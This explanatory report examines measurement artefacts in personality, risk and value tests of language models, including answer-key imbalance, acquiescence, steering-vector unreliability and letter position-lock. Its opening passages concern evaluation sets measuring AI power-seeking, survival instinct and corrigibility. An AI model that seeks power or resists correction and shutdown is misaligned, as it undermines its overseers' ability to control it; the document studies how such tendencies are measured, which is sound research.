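The answer keys for power-seeking and survival are uneven in opposite directions. A model that always answered A would seem keener to survive than to gain power, whatever its goals. If all the items had two options, a lean of 0.3 towards A would lower the power-seeking score by 3.7 points and raise the survival score by 3.6. This would tend to hide a real link between the two goals instead of creating a false one. Dhoot and colleagues did not use the corrigibility sets, so their figures do not show whether those keys are balanced.

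They trained four models to be risk-averse, and afterwards all four were more likely to choose a smaller, earlier reward. Because the keys were balanced, the earlier reward was the first answer on exactly half of the items. A new preference for the first answer could therefore explain the increase only if it overrode the models' choices often enough to pull their scores towards 50%.

Other versions of the questions have different keys. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses five sets in which the target answer is equally likely to be A or B, including one on survival instinct. A tester therefore needs to check the key of the version they use.

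Even when the answer letters are balanced, the answers can differ consistently in other ways. In the power-seeking examples printed in several of these studies, the power-seeking option accepts an offer of influence and the other option declines it. If most of the set follows this pattern, a model that tends to accept whatever it is offered will score high on power-seeking regardless of how the letters are assigned. The printed examples are too few to establish how common the pattern is.

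The answer keys can also be wrong. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 audit, found that some categories of the Advanced AI Risk questions had entirely inverted keys, and named power-seeking and wealth-seeking. An inverted key reverses the sign of every correlation between that test and others, whether the correlation comes from a trait or a bias.

People wrote about a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest. The audit found that Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. If the answer key for only one group was inverted, correcting it would reduce the gap from 63 points to 13, but the audit does not link the gap to the inverted keys. The two groups also differ in format. All of the human-written questions and none of the model-written ones end with "Answer:", and their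 headings vary. Two sets of questions about the same goal may therefore trigger different biases.

### Steering vectors and answer tokens

Researchers also use these questions to build steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. To build one for power-seeking, they record the model's activity when it gives the power-seeking answer and the other answer, and average the difference over many questions. Adding this average to the model's activity on a new question should make the power-seeking answer more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely.

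Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* with 40 sets of questions, including sets on power-seeking, survival and corrigibility. They used the chat models Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and randomised whether A or B, and "yes" or "no" where relevant, stood for the target answer. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths and measured how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rose with strength.

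The vectors were unreliable despite the balanced keys. In several sets, steering shifted the answers to almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. The effect often depended on which letter or word stood for the target answer. Steering towards "yes" generally worked better than steering towards "no", but the favoured letter was B in one of the corrigibility sets and A in a set on whether a model knows that it is a language model. These factors explained much of the variation between questions in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others.

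A vector can seem to work on average and still fail on half the questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that it adds 0.2 to the preference for the target answer because of the content, and 0.5 to the preference for A. The total effect on the preference for the target answer is +0.7 where that answer is A and −0.3 where it is B. With a balanced key, the average is 0.2, which is the correct content effect, but the preference moves the wrong way on half the questions. If A were the target answer on 80% of the questions, the average would be 0.5, most of it due to the letter.

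Tan and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary label bias because it affects how much steering changes an answer, rather than how often the model gives that answer without steering. Correcting the letters' probabilities does not remove it, because the same correction applies before and after steering and cancels out when the change is calculated.

Researchers have since looked for ways to predict whether a steering vector will be reliable. Joschka Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but the effects varied widely and were often the opposite of what was intended. Steering worked better when the differences in activity pointed in similar directions from question to question, and when the activity for the two kinds of answer was easier to tell apart. *Understanding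 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same two predictors.

A vector that partly promotes an answer word could make two goals look connected. Suppose a vector built from questions about power also raises scores on a survival test. The two goals may share a representation inside the model, or the vector may just promote "yes" on a test where "yes" usually counts towards survival. Comparing the vector's effect on items where "yes" counts towards survival with its effect on items where "no" does would help distinguish these explanations.

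## What do reversed items reveal about a model's scores?

Reverse-keyed items can cancel a response bias. If the tester analyzes the answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, they also show how large the bias is and how much it differs between models. Meyer and colleagues used this to ask whether models' scores on psychological tests differ because of their traits or their answering habits.

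Their 56 models included 46 open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Of the 29 tests the models took, five were the scales of the 300-item personality inventory, which cover openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, some with questionnaires and some with tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people for the personality inventory and 1,507 for the risk tests. In the main experiment, they gave the model each item in a new conversation and used its most probable answer.

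### Separating the trait from the bias

Let F be a model's average answer to the forward-keyed items, and R its average answer to the reverse-keyed items before any reverse scoring. A trait raises F and lowers R, while a bias towards high answers raises both. On a scale from 1 to 5, this gives two estimates:

- trait = 3 + (F − R)/2
- bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

Half the difference gives the trait because subtracting cancels the bias, and half the sum gives the bias because adding cancels the trait. The table applies both formulas to four invented respondents on a neuroticism scale.

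| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no bias | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Answers 4 to everything | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Slightly anxious, leans towards agreeing | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Calm, leans towards disagreeing | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

The half-difference doesn't require equal numbers of the two kinds of item, because it averages each kind separately. On the slightly unbalanced neuroticism scale, an ordinary score still contains a tenth of the bias, while the half-difference contains none.

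### Comparing the averages across models

The correlation between the same two averages shows whether respondents differ more in their traits or in their biases. If they differ mainly in how anxious they are, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, those with a high F also have a high R, and the correlation is positive.

The size of the correlation gives the share of the variation that comes from bias. Measured from the middle of the scale, F is T + b and R is −T + b, where T is the trait and b the bias. If the two are unrelated, the covariance of F and R is the variance of b minus the variance of T. Without noise, F and R each have a variance equal to the sum of those two variances, so their correlation is

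r = (variance of b − variance of T) ÷ (variance of b + variance of T).

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives

(1 + r)/2 = variance of b ÷ (variance of b + variance of T).

This quantity, the bias share, is 0 if respondents differ only in the trait, 1 if they differ only in bias, and 0.5 if the two vary equally.

For neuroticism, the correlation was +0.68 in models and −0.82 in people. The bias share is therefore (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. The other four traits gave similar results.

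| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The 51-model column leaves out the five models that gave the same number every time. For those models F equals R, which raises the correlation. Without them, bias still accounts for about 78% to 87% of the variation between models.

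With 56 models, the estimates are fairly imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for neuroticism runs from +0.51 to +0.80, which corresponds to a bias share of 76% to 90%. The interval may be too narrow, because models from the same family are not independent. Even so, the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to sampling error. Random noise in the answers would pull both correlations towards zero, making the gap look smaller.

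### When a test seems reliable

Before using a questionnaire score, psychologists usually check internal consistency, or how strongly the items correlate with one another after reverse scoring. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r̄,

alpha = k × r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄).

A shared response bias can produce a high alpha even when the items don't measure the same thing. Reverse scoring changes the sign of the bias on reverse-keyed items, so the bias makes items with the same keying correlate positively and items with opposite keying correlate negatively.

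Suppose models that do not differ in a trait take a ten-item test of it. Their biases account for 30% of the variance in each answer, and noise for the rest. If all ten items are forward-keyed, every pair correlates at 0.30 and alpha is 0.81, which would normally count as good. If five are reverse-keyed, 20 of the 45 pairs correlate at +0.30 and 25 at −0.30. The average correlation is then −0.03, and alpha falls to −0.48.

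Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across the 29 tests. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced tests the average correlation was near zero, and on one behavioural task alpha fell to −0.52. Tests with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had lower average item correlations (r = −0.95, 95% confidence interval −0.98 to −0.90).

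Tests with many reverse-keyed items also differ from the others in content, a problem that Jackson and Messick's study of the MMPI shared. The human sample serves as a control, because people took the same tests and any differences in the tests' coherence should have affected their answers too. In people, the correlation was only −0.41. They answered less consistently than the models on forward-keyed tests and more consistently on balanced ones, which is good evidence that the models' high consistency on forward-keyed tests came mostly from bias.

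The human correlation may differ from zero because people acquiesce a little, or because reverse-keyed items tend to measure a trait less well. Either would make balanced tests look less consistent.

### Negation, prompts and size

Language models sometimes mishandle negation. A model that overlooked the "not" in reverse-keyed items would give similar answers to regular and reverse-keyed items even without a bias toward high or low answers. Meyer and colleagues therefore recalculated the personality correlations using only reverse-keyed items without a negation, such as "I keep my cool". The correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08. The Barratt scales, which measure impulsiveness, also fitted the general pattern, although only one of their 30 items contains an explicit negation.

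The researchers also varied how they put the questions to the open-weight models. They hid or showed the preceding items, had the model write an answer or measured its next-token probabilities, and presented the answer scale in its usual or reversed order. In two other conditions, they showed the model a real participant's earlier answers before each new item. The correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. Measuring token probabilities matters because always taking the most probable answer can make a slight preference look absolute.

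Size made little difference to this pattern. The correlations for models below and above 7.5 billion parameters differed by at most 0.09 in any condition. Larger open-weight models tended to have slightly smaller biases, with correlations between size and absolute bias of −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits. None of these was significant, but with 46 models a correlation would have to reach about 0.29 to be so, and size could still have a modest benefit.

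### Choosing the items chooses the profile

Suppose a model has a trait estimate of 3 on each of five personality scales and a bias of +0.6. A tester can produce either of two profiles by choosing which items to use. With only forward-keyed items, the model scores 3.6 on every trait and looks sociable, agreeable and anxious. With only reverse-keyed items, it scores 2.4 on every trait and looks withdrawn, disagreeable and calm.

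Meyer and colleagues compared the two profiles on 14 tests that had both kinds of item. The gap between the profiles shows how far a published profile could shift, but it isn't separate evidence of bias because it is twice the bias by definition. The average absolute bias was 0.48 in open-weight models and 0.23 in proprietary ones. It was larger on the risk tests (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30), possibly because personality inventories and the usual patterns of answers to them appear more often in training data.

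The ten proprietary models were less biased overall than the open-weight ones across the five personality traits, but the difference was statistically significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. F and R were positively correlated in the proprietary models, but more weakly than in the open-weight ones. The researchers tested the proprietary models in April and May 2026, so the results do not cover newer releases such as GPT-6.

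Whether the proprietary models are more biased than people depends on the comparison. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared them with the average human, whose bias over the 14 tests was only 0.09, and concluded that even the most capable models fall outside the human range. That comparison is too strict, because averaging many people cancels biases that run in opposite directions. Comparing the models with individuals is too lenient, because noise inflates one person's measured bias. With 60 items and a noise standard deviation of 1 on each answer, an unbiased person's estimate would typically be off by about 0.13. The fairest conclusion is that the best models come close to people on some traits and not on others.

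### Lotteries and other tasks

Behavioural tasks, in which the model makes a choice instead of describing itself, followed the same pattern as the questionnaires, so they did not remove the bias. Testers can reverse items in these tasks too. In lettered lotteries, for example, they can make B the riskier option in some problems and A in others.

Decisions from Description, one of the two tasks in the profile comparison, can make a risk preference look like a label bias. The riskier option had one label when the gambles involved gains and the other when they involved losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A model with the same preferences would choose the same letter in both kinds of problem, even if it had no label bias. The lottery task gives clearer evidence because its keying is not linked to gains and losses in this way.

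### Large biases or small differences in trait?

The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because biases vary a lot or because traits vary little. Suppose biases had a standard deviation of 0.2 points in both people and models. If the bias share were 9% for people and 84% for models, the standard deviation of traits would be about 0.64 for people and only 0.09 for models. The models' bias share would be higher only because they differed much less in personality.

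Both explanations seem to apply. The open-weight models' biases were larger than most people's, and their trait estimates were also closer together. For the proprietary models, similarity in traits probably matters more, because their biases on some scales were no larger than the median person's. Ten proprietary models are too few to determine how much each explanation contributes.

The trait estimates as a group clustered near the middle of the scale on all five traits. If the models resembled one another because their developers train them all to be helpful and polite, one would expect high agreeableness and low neuroticism instead. A model that ignores the content of the items gets estimates near the middle, because it answers both kinds of item similarly and the half-difference is close to zero. For many of the models, then, the similarity may be a sign that the content had little effect.

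But the bias share cannot show that models have no personality. If every model had an agreeableness of 4.2, agreeableness would add nothing to the variation between them, and even small biases would produce a share near 100%. The estimates for each model are better evidence of personality than the share.

### What the bias is a preference for

The bias runs in both directions, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain it. Training could still be a cause, because developers train their models differently, which could bias them in different directions.

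On a scale from "1 = strongly disagree" to "5 = strongly agree", a model that tends to give high answers may favour agreement, the number 5 or the last option, and the half-sum is positive in each case. Reversing the scale for the whole test can help to identify the cause. If the model's lean towards agreement becomes a lean towards disagreement, it was favouring the number or the place in the list. Reversal does not remove the problem, because any such preference still affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in the same way.

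Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items. In principle, this would separate a preference for a number or position from the trait without requiring new statements. They have not tested it, and it would not separate out a preference for agreement itself.

### When reversed items are not opposites

The two estimates assume that a reverse-keyed item measures the exact opposite of a forward-keyed one, but "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are not quite opposites.

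Suppose nobody has any bias, but the trait behind the forward-keyed items correlates at only 0.8 with the trait behind the reverse-keyed ones. F and R would then correlate at −0.8, and the formula would give a bias share of 10%. Items that are imperfect opposites could therefore explain most or all of the 9% to 16% found in people, but they cannot easily explain the results for models. Even if the two kinds of item measured unrelated traits, the correlation would be zero and the bias share 50%. To get +0.68, something has to make answers to both kinds of item rise and fall together.

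A model could disagree with both an item and its reverse because of their content. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume that the respondent has a body or a social life. One model may answer as if it were a person, while another does not claim any such experience and disagrees with both this statement and "I prefer a quiet evening at home". The second model would seem to tend to disagree, but it was responding to the items' content, which this report does not count as a response style.

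The instructions told the models to act as respondents, and models may differ in how literally they follow this. A tester could check by estimating the bias separately for items that assume a human life and items that don't, such as opinions about a policy. If the bias appeared only on the first kind, a tendency to avoid claiming human experiences would be the better explanation. The lottery results suggest that this tendency doesn't fully explain the bias, because a model can choose a gamble without claiming any human experience.

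### One model playing many people

Two audits offer a useful comparison because their models had to answer surveys as particular people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a Lithuanian survey in which 263 employees answered 68 items about their work and changes in their organisation. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and position, and asked the models to answer as each person would.

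In 31 of the models, they also correlated forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items across the simulated people, before any reverse scoring. The average correlation was negative in every model, with a mean of −0.52. It was weakest in gpt-5.4-mini, at −0.08. So these models did respond to the reversal, at least when given the whole questionnaire at once.

This is consistent with the positive correlations between models. When one model plays many people, its response bias stays much the same while the profiles change the trait it expresses, so differences in scores mostly reflect the trait. When many models answer as themselves, their biases vary but their traits may hardly differ. A bias share describes a group of respondents, so the same model can belong to one group with a low share and another with a high one.

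### How a scoring error created acquiescence

The first published version of the audit reported that gpt-5.4-mini acquiesced more than people did, by 1.29 standard deviations of the human scores. A correction reduced the difference to 0.21. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) explain the error in a second audit, *Probable but Not Valid*.

The data file stored people's answers to the 13 reverse-keyed items after reverse scoring, but stored the models' answers as given. The index of acquiescence was the average of the forward-keyed items minus the average of the reverse-keyed items. The table shows how this affects the index for an employee and a model that give identical answers.

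| | Forward-keyed item | Reverse-keyed item, as answered | Reverse-keyed item, as stored | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The model appears to acquiesce by two points more than the employee, although neither has agreed with both statements.

If T is the trait and b the bias, the employee's index is (T + b) − (T − b) = 2b, and the model's is (T + b) − (−T + b) = 2T. The comparison therefore compared people's bias with the model's trait, so a model that answered consistently could look acquiescent. If the file had stored both sets of answers as given, the index would have measured how clearly respondents distinguished the two kinds of item. On that measure, people scored 2.00 and gpt-5.4-mini scored 1.51, so the model would have scored lower than people instead of higher.

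The error also affected the audit's main results, which compared the models' answers with people's in several ways. Correcting it made the pattern of correlations between items more human-like in all 36 rescored models. It also moved gpt-5.4-mini from first to tenth in the overall ranking.

Checking one item would have revealed the mistake. For "I usually resist new ideas", the stored human average was 4.14 and the model's was 1.97, which looks like strong disagreement. Before reverse scoring, the human average was 1.86, so people and the model had answered almost identically. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend checking at least one item with an obvious expected answer before comparing two sets of scores.

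### The balanced acquiescence index

The corrected figure comes from a balanced index, which is the half-sum on a scale from 0 to 1. It takes four steps.

1. Use the answers as given, without reverse scoring, and rescale them so that the lowest option is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Average the forward-keyed items and the reverse-keyed items separately.
3. Take the mean of the two averages and subtract 0.5.
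4. To compare a model with people, subtract the human average of the index and divide by its standard deviation across people.

The employee in the table answered 4 and 2, which become 0.75 and 0.25. The mean of these is 0.5, so the index is zero. Someone who answered 4 to both items would have an index of +0.25.

The separate averages in the second step matter because the two scales used for the index have 20 forward-keyed items and 13 reverse-keyed ones. If an employee gave 4 to every forward-keyed item and 2 to every reverse-keyed item, a plain average of all 33 rescaled answers would be 0.55. The larger number of forward-keyed items would be the only reason for this apparent slight tendency to agree.

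On the balanced index, the 37 models acquiesced more than people by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. The differences ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models agreed less than people did, and all five OpenAI models agreed more. This is consistent with training affecting the direction of the bias, but models from one developer have too much in common to count as independent cases.

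In a test of six models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė added an instruction to use the full scale, vary the answers as a real person would, and not be too agreeable. The models spread their answers more widely, but their average acquiescence rose from 0.21 to 0.33 standard deviations above the human level.

### Agreement, caution or misreading

A positive balanced index shows that a respondent gave high answers too often, but it doesn't show why. Scoring forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately can help explain it, as in the second audit. Besides 47 ordinary language models, that audit tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives the difference from people in standard deviations of the human index. The first column of figures is the average of the other two, apart from rounding.

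| Model | Balanced index | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.54 | +3.41 | +3.68 |
| Jev 1.13 | +1.01 | +1.10 | +0.92 |
| Kev 4B | +1.57 | +0.18 | +2.95 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +2.68 | −0.85 | +6.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing text | +0.53 | −0.66 | +1.71 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | +0.21 | +0.35 | +0.07 |

Solar Decide Flash and Jev 1.13 agreed more than people did with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as an acquiescent respondent would. Kev 4B and Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed too much only with the reverse-keyed items, which suggests the models misread these items. Microsoft-Decision-1 gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average rating of 3.86, compared with 1.86 for people. It seems to have treated most of the reversed statements as if they favoured change.

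GPT-6 Luna shows a milder pattern that can also come from cautious answers near the middle of the scale. Employees in this survey mostly agreed with the forward-keyed items and disagreed with the reverse-keyed ones, so a model that stays closer to the middle gives lower answers than they did to the first kind and higher answers to the second. If the two shifts are equal, they cancel in the balanced index. Most models in both audits avoided the ends of the scale, so a high average on the reverse-keyed items alone does not prove that a model misread them.

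The result also depended on how the answers were obtained. GPT-6 Luna's balanced index was +1.48 when it served as a decision model and +0.53 when it wrote text. The two versions received different prompts and may not be exactly the same model, so the answer format is only one possible cause of the difference.

Misreading could also explain the positive correlations that Meyer and colleagues found. If models read "I keep my cool" as another statement about anxiety, both averages, F and R, will be higher for more neurotic models. The averages will then correlate positively because models differ in neuroticism, and the formula will count those differences as bias. The test without negations makes this explanation less likely, but a model can also miss a reversal that has no "not" in it.

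Misreading reversed items would produce a different pattern of bias from a habit of giving high answers. A model that misread reversed items, and was agreeable but not anxious, would give high answers to both regular and reversed agreeableness items and low answers to both kinds of neuroticism item. Its estimated bias would be positive for agreeableness and negative for neuroticism. A habit of giving high answers would make the bias positive on both scales. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias tended to have the same direction across scales, especially within one inventory, which favours the habit explanation.

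## What does counterbalancing remove, and what can it hide?

Counterbalancing removes a model's bias towards a letter or position from its average score, but the average does not show how large the bias was. The invented figures below give the percentage of runs in which each of three models chooses a gamble over guaranteed money.

| Model | Gamble is option A | Gamble is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
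| Slightly prefers the gamble, leans towards A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Undecided, with no lean | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always answers B | 0 | 100 | 50 |

In the top row, the lean adds 20 points in one order and subtracts 20 in the other. The position-locked model in the bottom row has the same average as the undecided model.

A strong bias towards one letter can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model prefers the gamble by three to one based on content, but also favours the letter A by 99 to one. Multiplying the odds gives 297 to 1 for the gamble when it is option A and 1 to 33 when it is option B. These odds correspond to probabilities of 99.7% and 2.9%, which average 51.3%, whereas the model would choose the gamble 75% of the time without the letter bias. A tester who collects 20 written answers in each order will often get A every time, but one who can see the token probabilities can recover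 the three-to-one preference by averaging the logarithms of the odds across the two orders, as PriDe does.

Answering by letter can make scores on two balanced tests correlate. Suppose every model would score 90% on a test of honesty and 90% on a test of fairness if it answered by content. A model that answers half the items on each test by letter scores 50% on those items and 90% on the rest, so it gets 70% on both tests. If models differ in how many items they answer by letter, those that do it more will score lower on both tests.

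### Nine models and 18 dilemmas

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 18 dilemmas that no rule could settle, such as candour against care or tradition against innovation, and posed them in Korean to nine models. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times with the options in each order.

They summarised the answers with an extremity index. If P is the share of a model's 40 answers that favour one of the two values, the extremity for that dilemma is

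2 × |P − 0.5|,

and the index is the average over the 18 dilemmas. It is 1 if the model always chooses the same value within each dilemma, and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. A tester might take a low figure as a sign that the model has no firm values.

The position-lock fraction is the share of dilemmas on which a model picks the same letter most of the time in both orders. In a dilemma about fairness, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so its P was 0.50. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options switched places, and chose fairness 93% of the time.

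| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The two measures correlate at −0.986, largely because of how they are defined. A fully locked dilemma has a P of 0.5 and adds nothing to the index, so a model that locks on 11 of 18 dilemmas can hardly score above 7/18, or 0.39. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on other evidence. The ceiling is approximate because the lock measure depends only on the majority answer in each order. A model that answers A 20 times out of 20 in one order and 11 times out of 20 in the other counts as locked, but it has chosen one value 29 times out of 40, which gives an extremity of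 0.45.

No condition varies letters and places independently, so each lock may be on a letter, a place or both.

### How many locks would chance produce?

An undecided model that answers at random will sometimes choose the same letter most often in both orders. With 20 answers per order, A gets the majority 41.2% of the time, B does equally often, and the rest are ties. The chance of the same majority letter twice is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so such a model would appear to lock onto one letter in about six of the 18 dilemmas.

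DeepSeek's 18 locks and Opus's 11 are more than chance would plausibly produce, but Sonnet's nine are not (p ≈ 0.12), and Won and colleagues treat its case as undetermined. The evidence that Sonnet's locks are not due to chance is stronger than this test suggests. Its average extremity on its nine unlocked dilemmas was 0.87, so it can have answered at random on very few of them. If it answered at random on about ten dilemmas in all, chance would produce three or four locks, not nine. Testing the letter counts within each dilemma would be more decisive than comparing majorities.

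Opus's extremity was 0.17 on the 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the seven unlocked ones, so its overall figure of 0.34 describes neither group well. A dilemma counts as unlocked only if its content affected the answer, so the 0.62 is not an estimate of how firmly Opus would choose on all 18.

### The client, the reasoning setting and the language

If the locked models were simply undecided, they should stay undecided when a tester reaches them through different software. Won and colleagues first tested the models through typical clients, the programs people use to access a model. They used Anthropic's command-line program for the Claude models and, for DeepSeek, a general agent program that limited how much the model could reason. They then repeated the test through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), with and without reasoning.

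| Model | Measure | Typical client | API, no reasoning | API, reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Lock fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Lock fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| | Lock fraction | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

DeepSeek has no middle figures because it returned empty replies without a reasoning budget. Its jump from 0.06 to 0.63 shows that the low figure did not reflect a stable lack of preference. But as Won and colleagues stress, the higher figures are not the models' "true" values either, because the choices may depend on the client.

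For Opus and Sonnet, the rise in extremity came from changing the client while reasoning stayed off. With reasoning enabled, the number of locked dilemmas fell further, but extremity did not rise. In Opus the number fell from seven to four, but it is doubtful that reasoning caused this, because even at the highest effort setting Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers, and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas. Sonnet reasoned before 598 of its 720 answers.

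A related experiment varied the effort setting on a later model, Claude Opus 5, using English versions of the dilemmas. The share of answers preceded by reasoning rose from zero to 21.8%, while extremity stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. The model never locked on more than one dilemma, so reasoning had almost no locking to remove. In Korean, with reasoning explicitly enabled, it locked on three dilemmas.

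Language affected the other models' answers too. Won and colleagues repeated the test in English with every model except DeepSeek. The share of answers favouring a given value changed by 15 to 26 percentage points on average, and each model changed sides on two to six dilemmas. Opus's extremity rose from 0.66 to 0.82, while GPT-5.5's fell from 0.96 to 0.87.

It is unclear why a client would cause locks. An obvious candidate is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a client sends with each question. Adding a typical agent's system prompt to API requests shifted Opus's answers by 17 points on average and Sonnet's by 13, but it moved Opus slightly further from the answers it gave through Anthropic's client. Changing the client does not always matter. GPT-5.5 gave almost the same answers through OpenAI's client and OpenAI's API, but its answers shifted by 25 points in a third program.

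The client also affected refusals. Opus declined to choose in 74 of 720 runs through the API, often on the grounds that a single letter would distort its judgement, but never declined through Anthropic's client. In one dilemma, 26 of Haiku's 40 replies were refusals or hedges, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The researchers' original software extracted a letter from that sentence and counted it as a choice, which made the dilemma falsely appear locked. They now count a reply only if it begins with A or B.

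### Disagreements that survive

Under counterbalancing, a model that always picks the same position or label chooses candour 50% of the time. If one model chooses candour 90% of the time and another chooses it 10% of the time, both must have responded to the content. Won and colleagues counted a disagreement only if the two models were on opposite sides of 50% and each was more than 10 points away from it.

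They found 136 such disagreements among the 36 pairs of models. None involved DeepSeek, so the other 28 pairs averaged almost five each. Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on ten dilemmas, and Fable 5 and Gemini on nine. Raising the required distance to 16 points left 113 disagreements. With no required distance, Opus and Sonnet were on opposite sides in seven dilemmas, but only two of these met the 10-point requirement.

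The compared models used different clients, and changing only the client moved Opus across the midpoint on four dilemmas, so some of the 136 disagreements may come from the clients. Ten disagreements between two models is more than any model had with itself when its client or language changed, so the largest differences probably come from the models themselves.

### A five-step check

Won and colleagues turn their findings into a procedure for any two-option test without correct answers.

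1. Present every item in both orders.
2. For each item, record whether the majority letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of such items beside every measure of how firmly the model chooses.
4. Do not interpret a low measure of firmness until a lock has been ruled out. This means comparing the lock fraction, with its margin of error, against the chance floor and a tolerance fixed in advance.
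5. If there are more than a few locks, also report how firmly the model chooses on the unlocked items, and state that this figure covers only those items.

The chance floor depends on how many answers the tester samples per order. With one answer per order, an undecided model will choose the same letter in both orders half the time, because a single answer cannot produce a tie. The floor of 0.339 applies only to 20 answers per order.

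### Does a lock express indifference?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Utility Engineering*, that a model forced to choose between two outcomes it values equally may express indifference by always answering A, or always B. On this view, an average of 50% is the right score for a locked item.

Their evidence comes from forced choices among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They fitted a model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts

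P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average utility get a probability of 50%. In a wide range of language models, averaging over both orders before fitting led to much better predictions of choices that had been held back. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models, and the utilities predicted held-back choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

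Better prediction after averaging the two orders is weak evidence for the indifference account. In a locked pair, the model chooses the same letter in both orders, so either order alone seems to show a firm preference for the outcome with that letter. Averaging removes this false preference, which should improve prediction whether the model uses the letter to express indifference or chooses it out of meaningless habit.

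When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered A in both orders. In both orders, it also chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The model had clearly taken the content into account, unlike a respondent who never reads the question.

But a fixed letter habit combined with a weak preference would produce the same answers. Suppose the habit favours A by 10 to 1, and the model prefers $3,000 to the car by 2 to 1. The odds for the money are then 20 to 1 when it is option A and 1 to 5 when it is option B, so the model answers A both times. If the model prefers $10,000 to the car by 30 to 1, the odds are 300 to 1 and 3 to 1, and it takes the money both times. The averaged score of 50% at $3,000 here hides the model's 2 to 1 preference for the money.

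### What would separate the explanations?

A locked pair therefore has at least three possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions. The table takes each in its simplest form.

| Test | The model ignores the content | A letter habit outweighs a weak preference | The letter expresses indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one option much better | Same letter in both orders | Firm choice of the better option | Firm choice of the better option |
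| Average the log odds over both orders | Zero | The weak preference | Zero |
| Measure the letter habit on pairs with a clear preference | No such pairs | As strong as on locked pairs | Little or none |
| Offer "I am indifferent" as an option | Same letter or place as before | Mostly the preferred option | "I am indifferent" |

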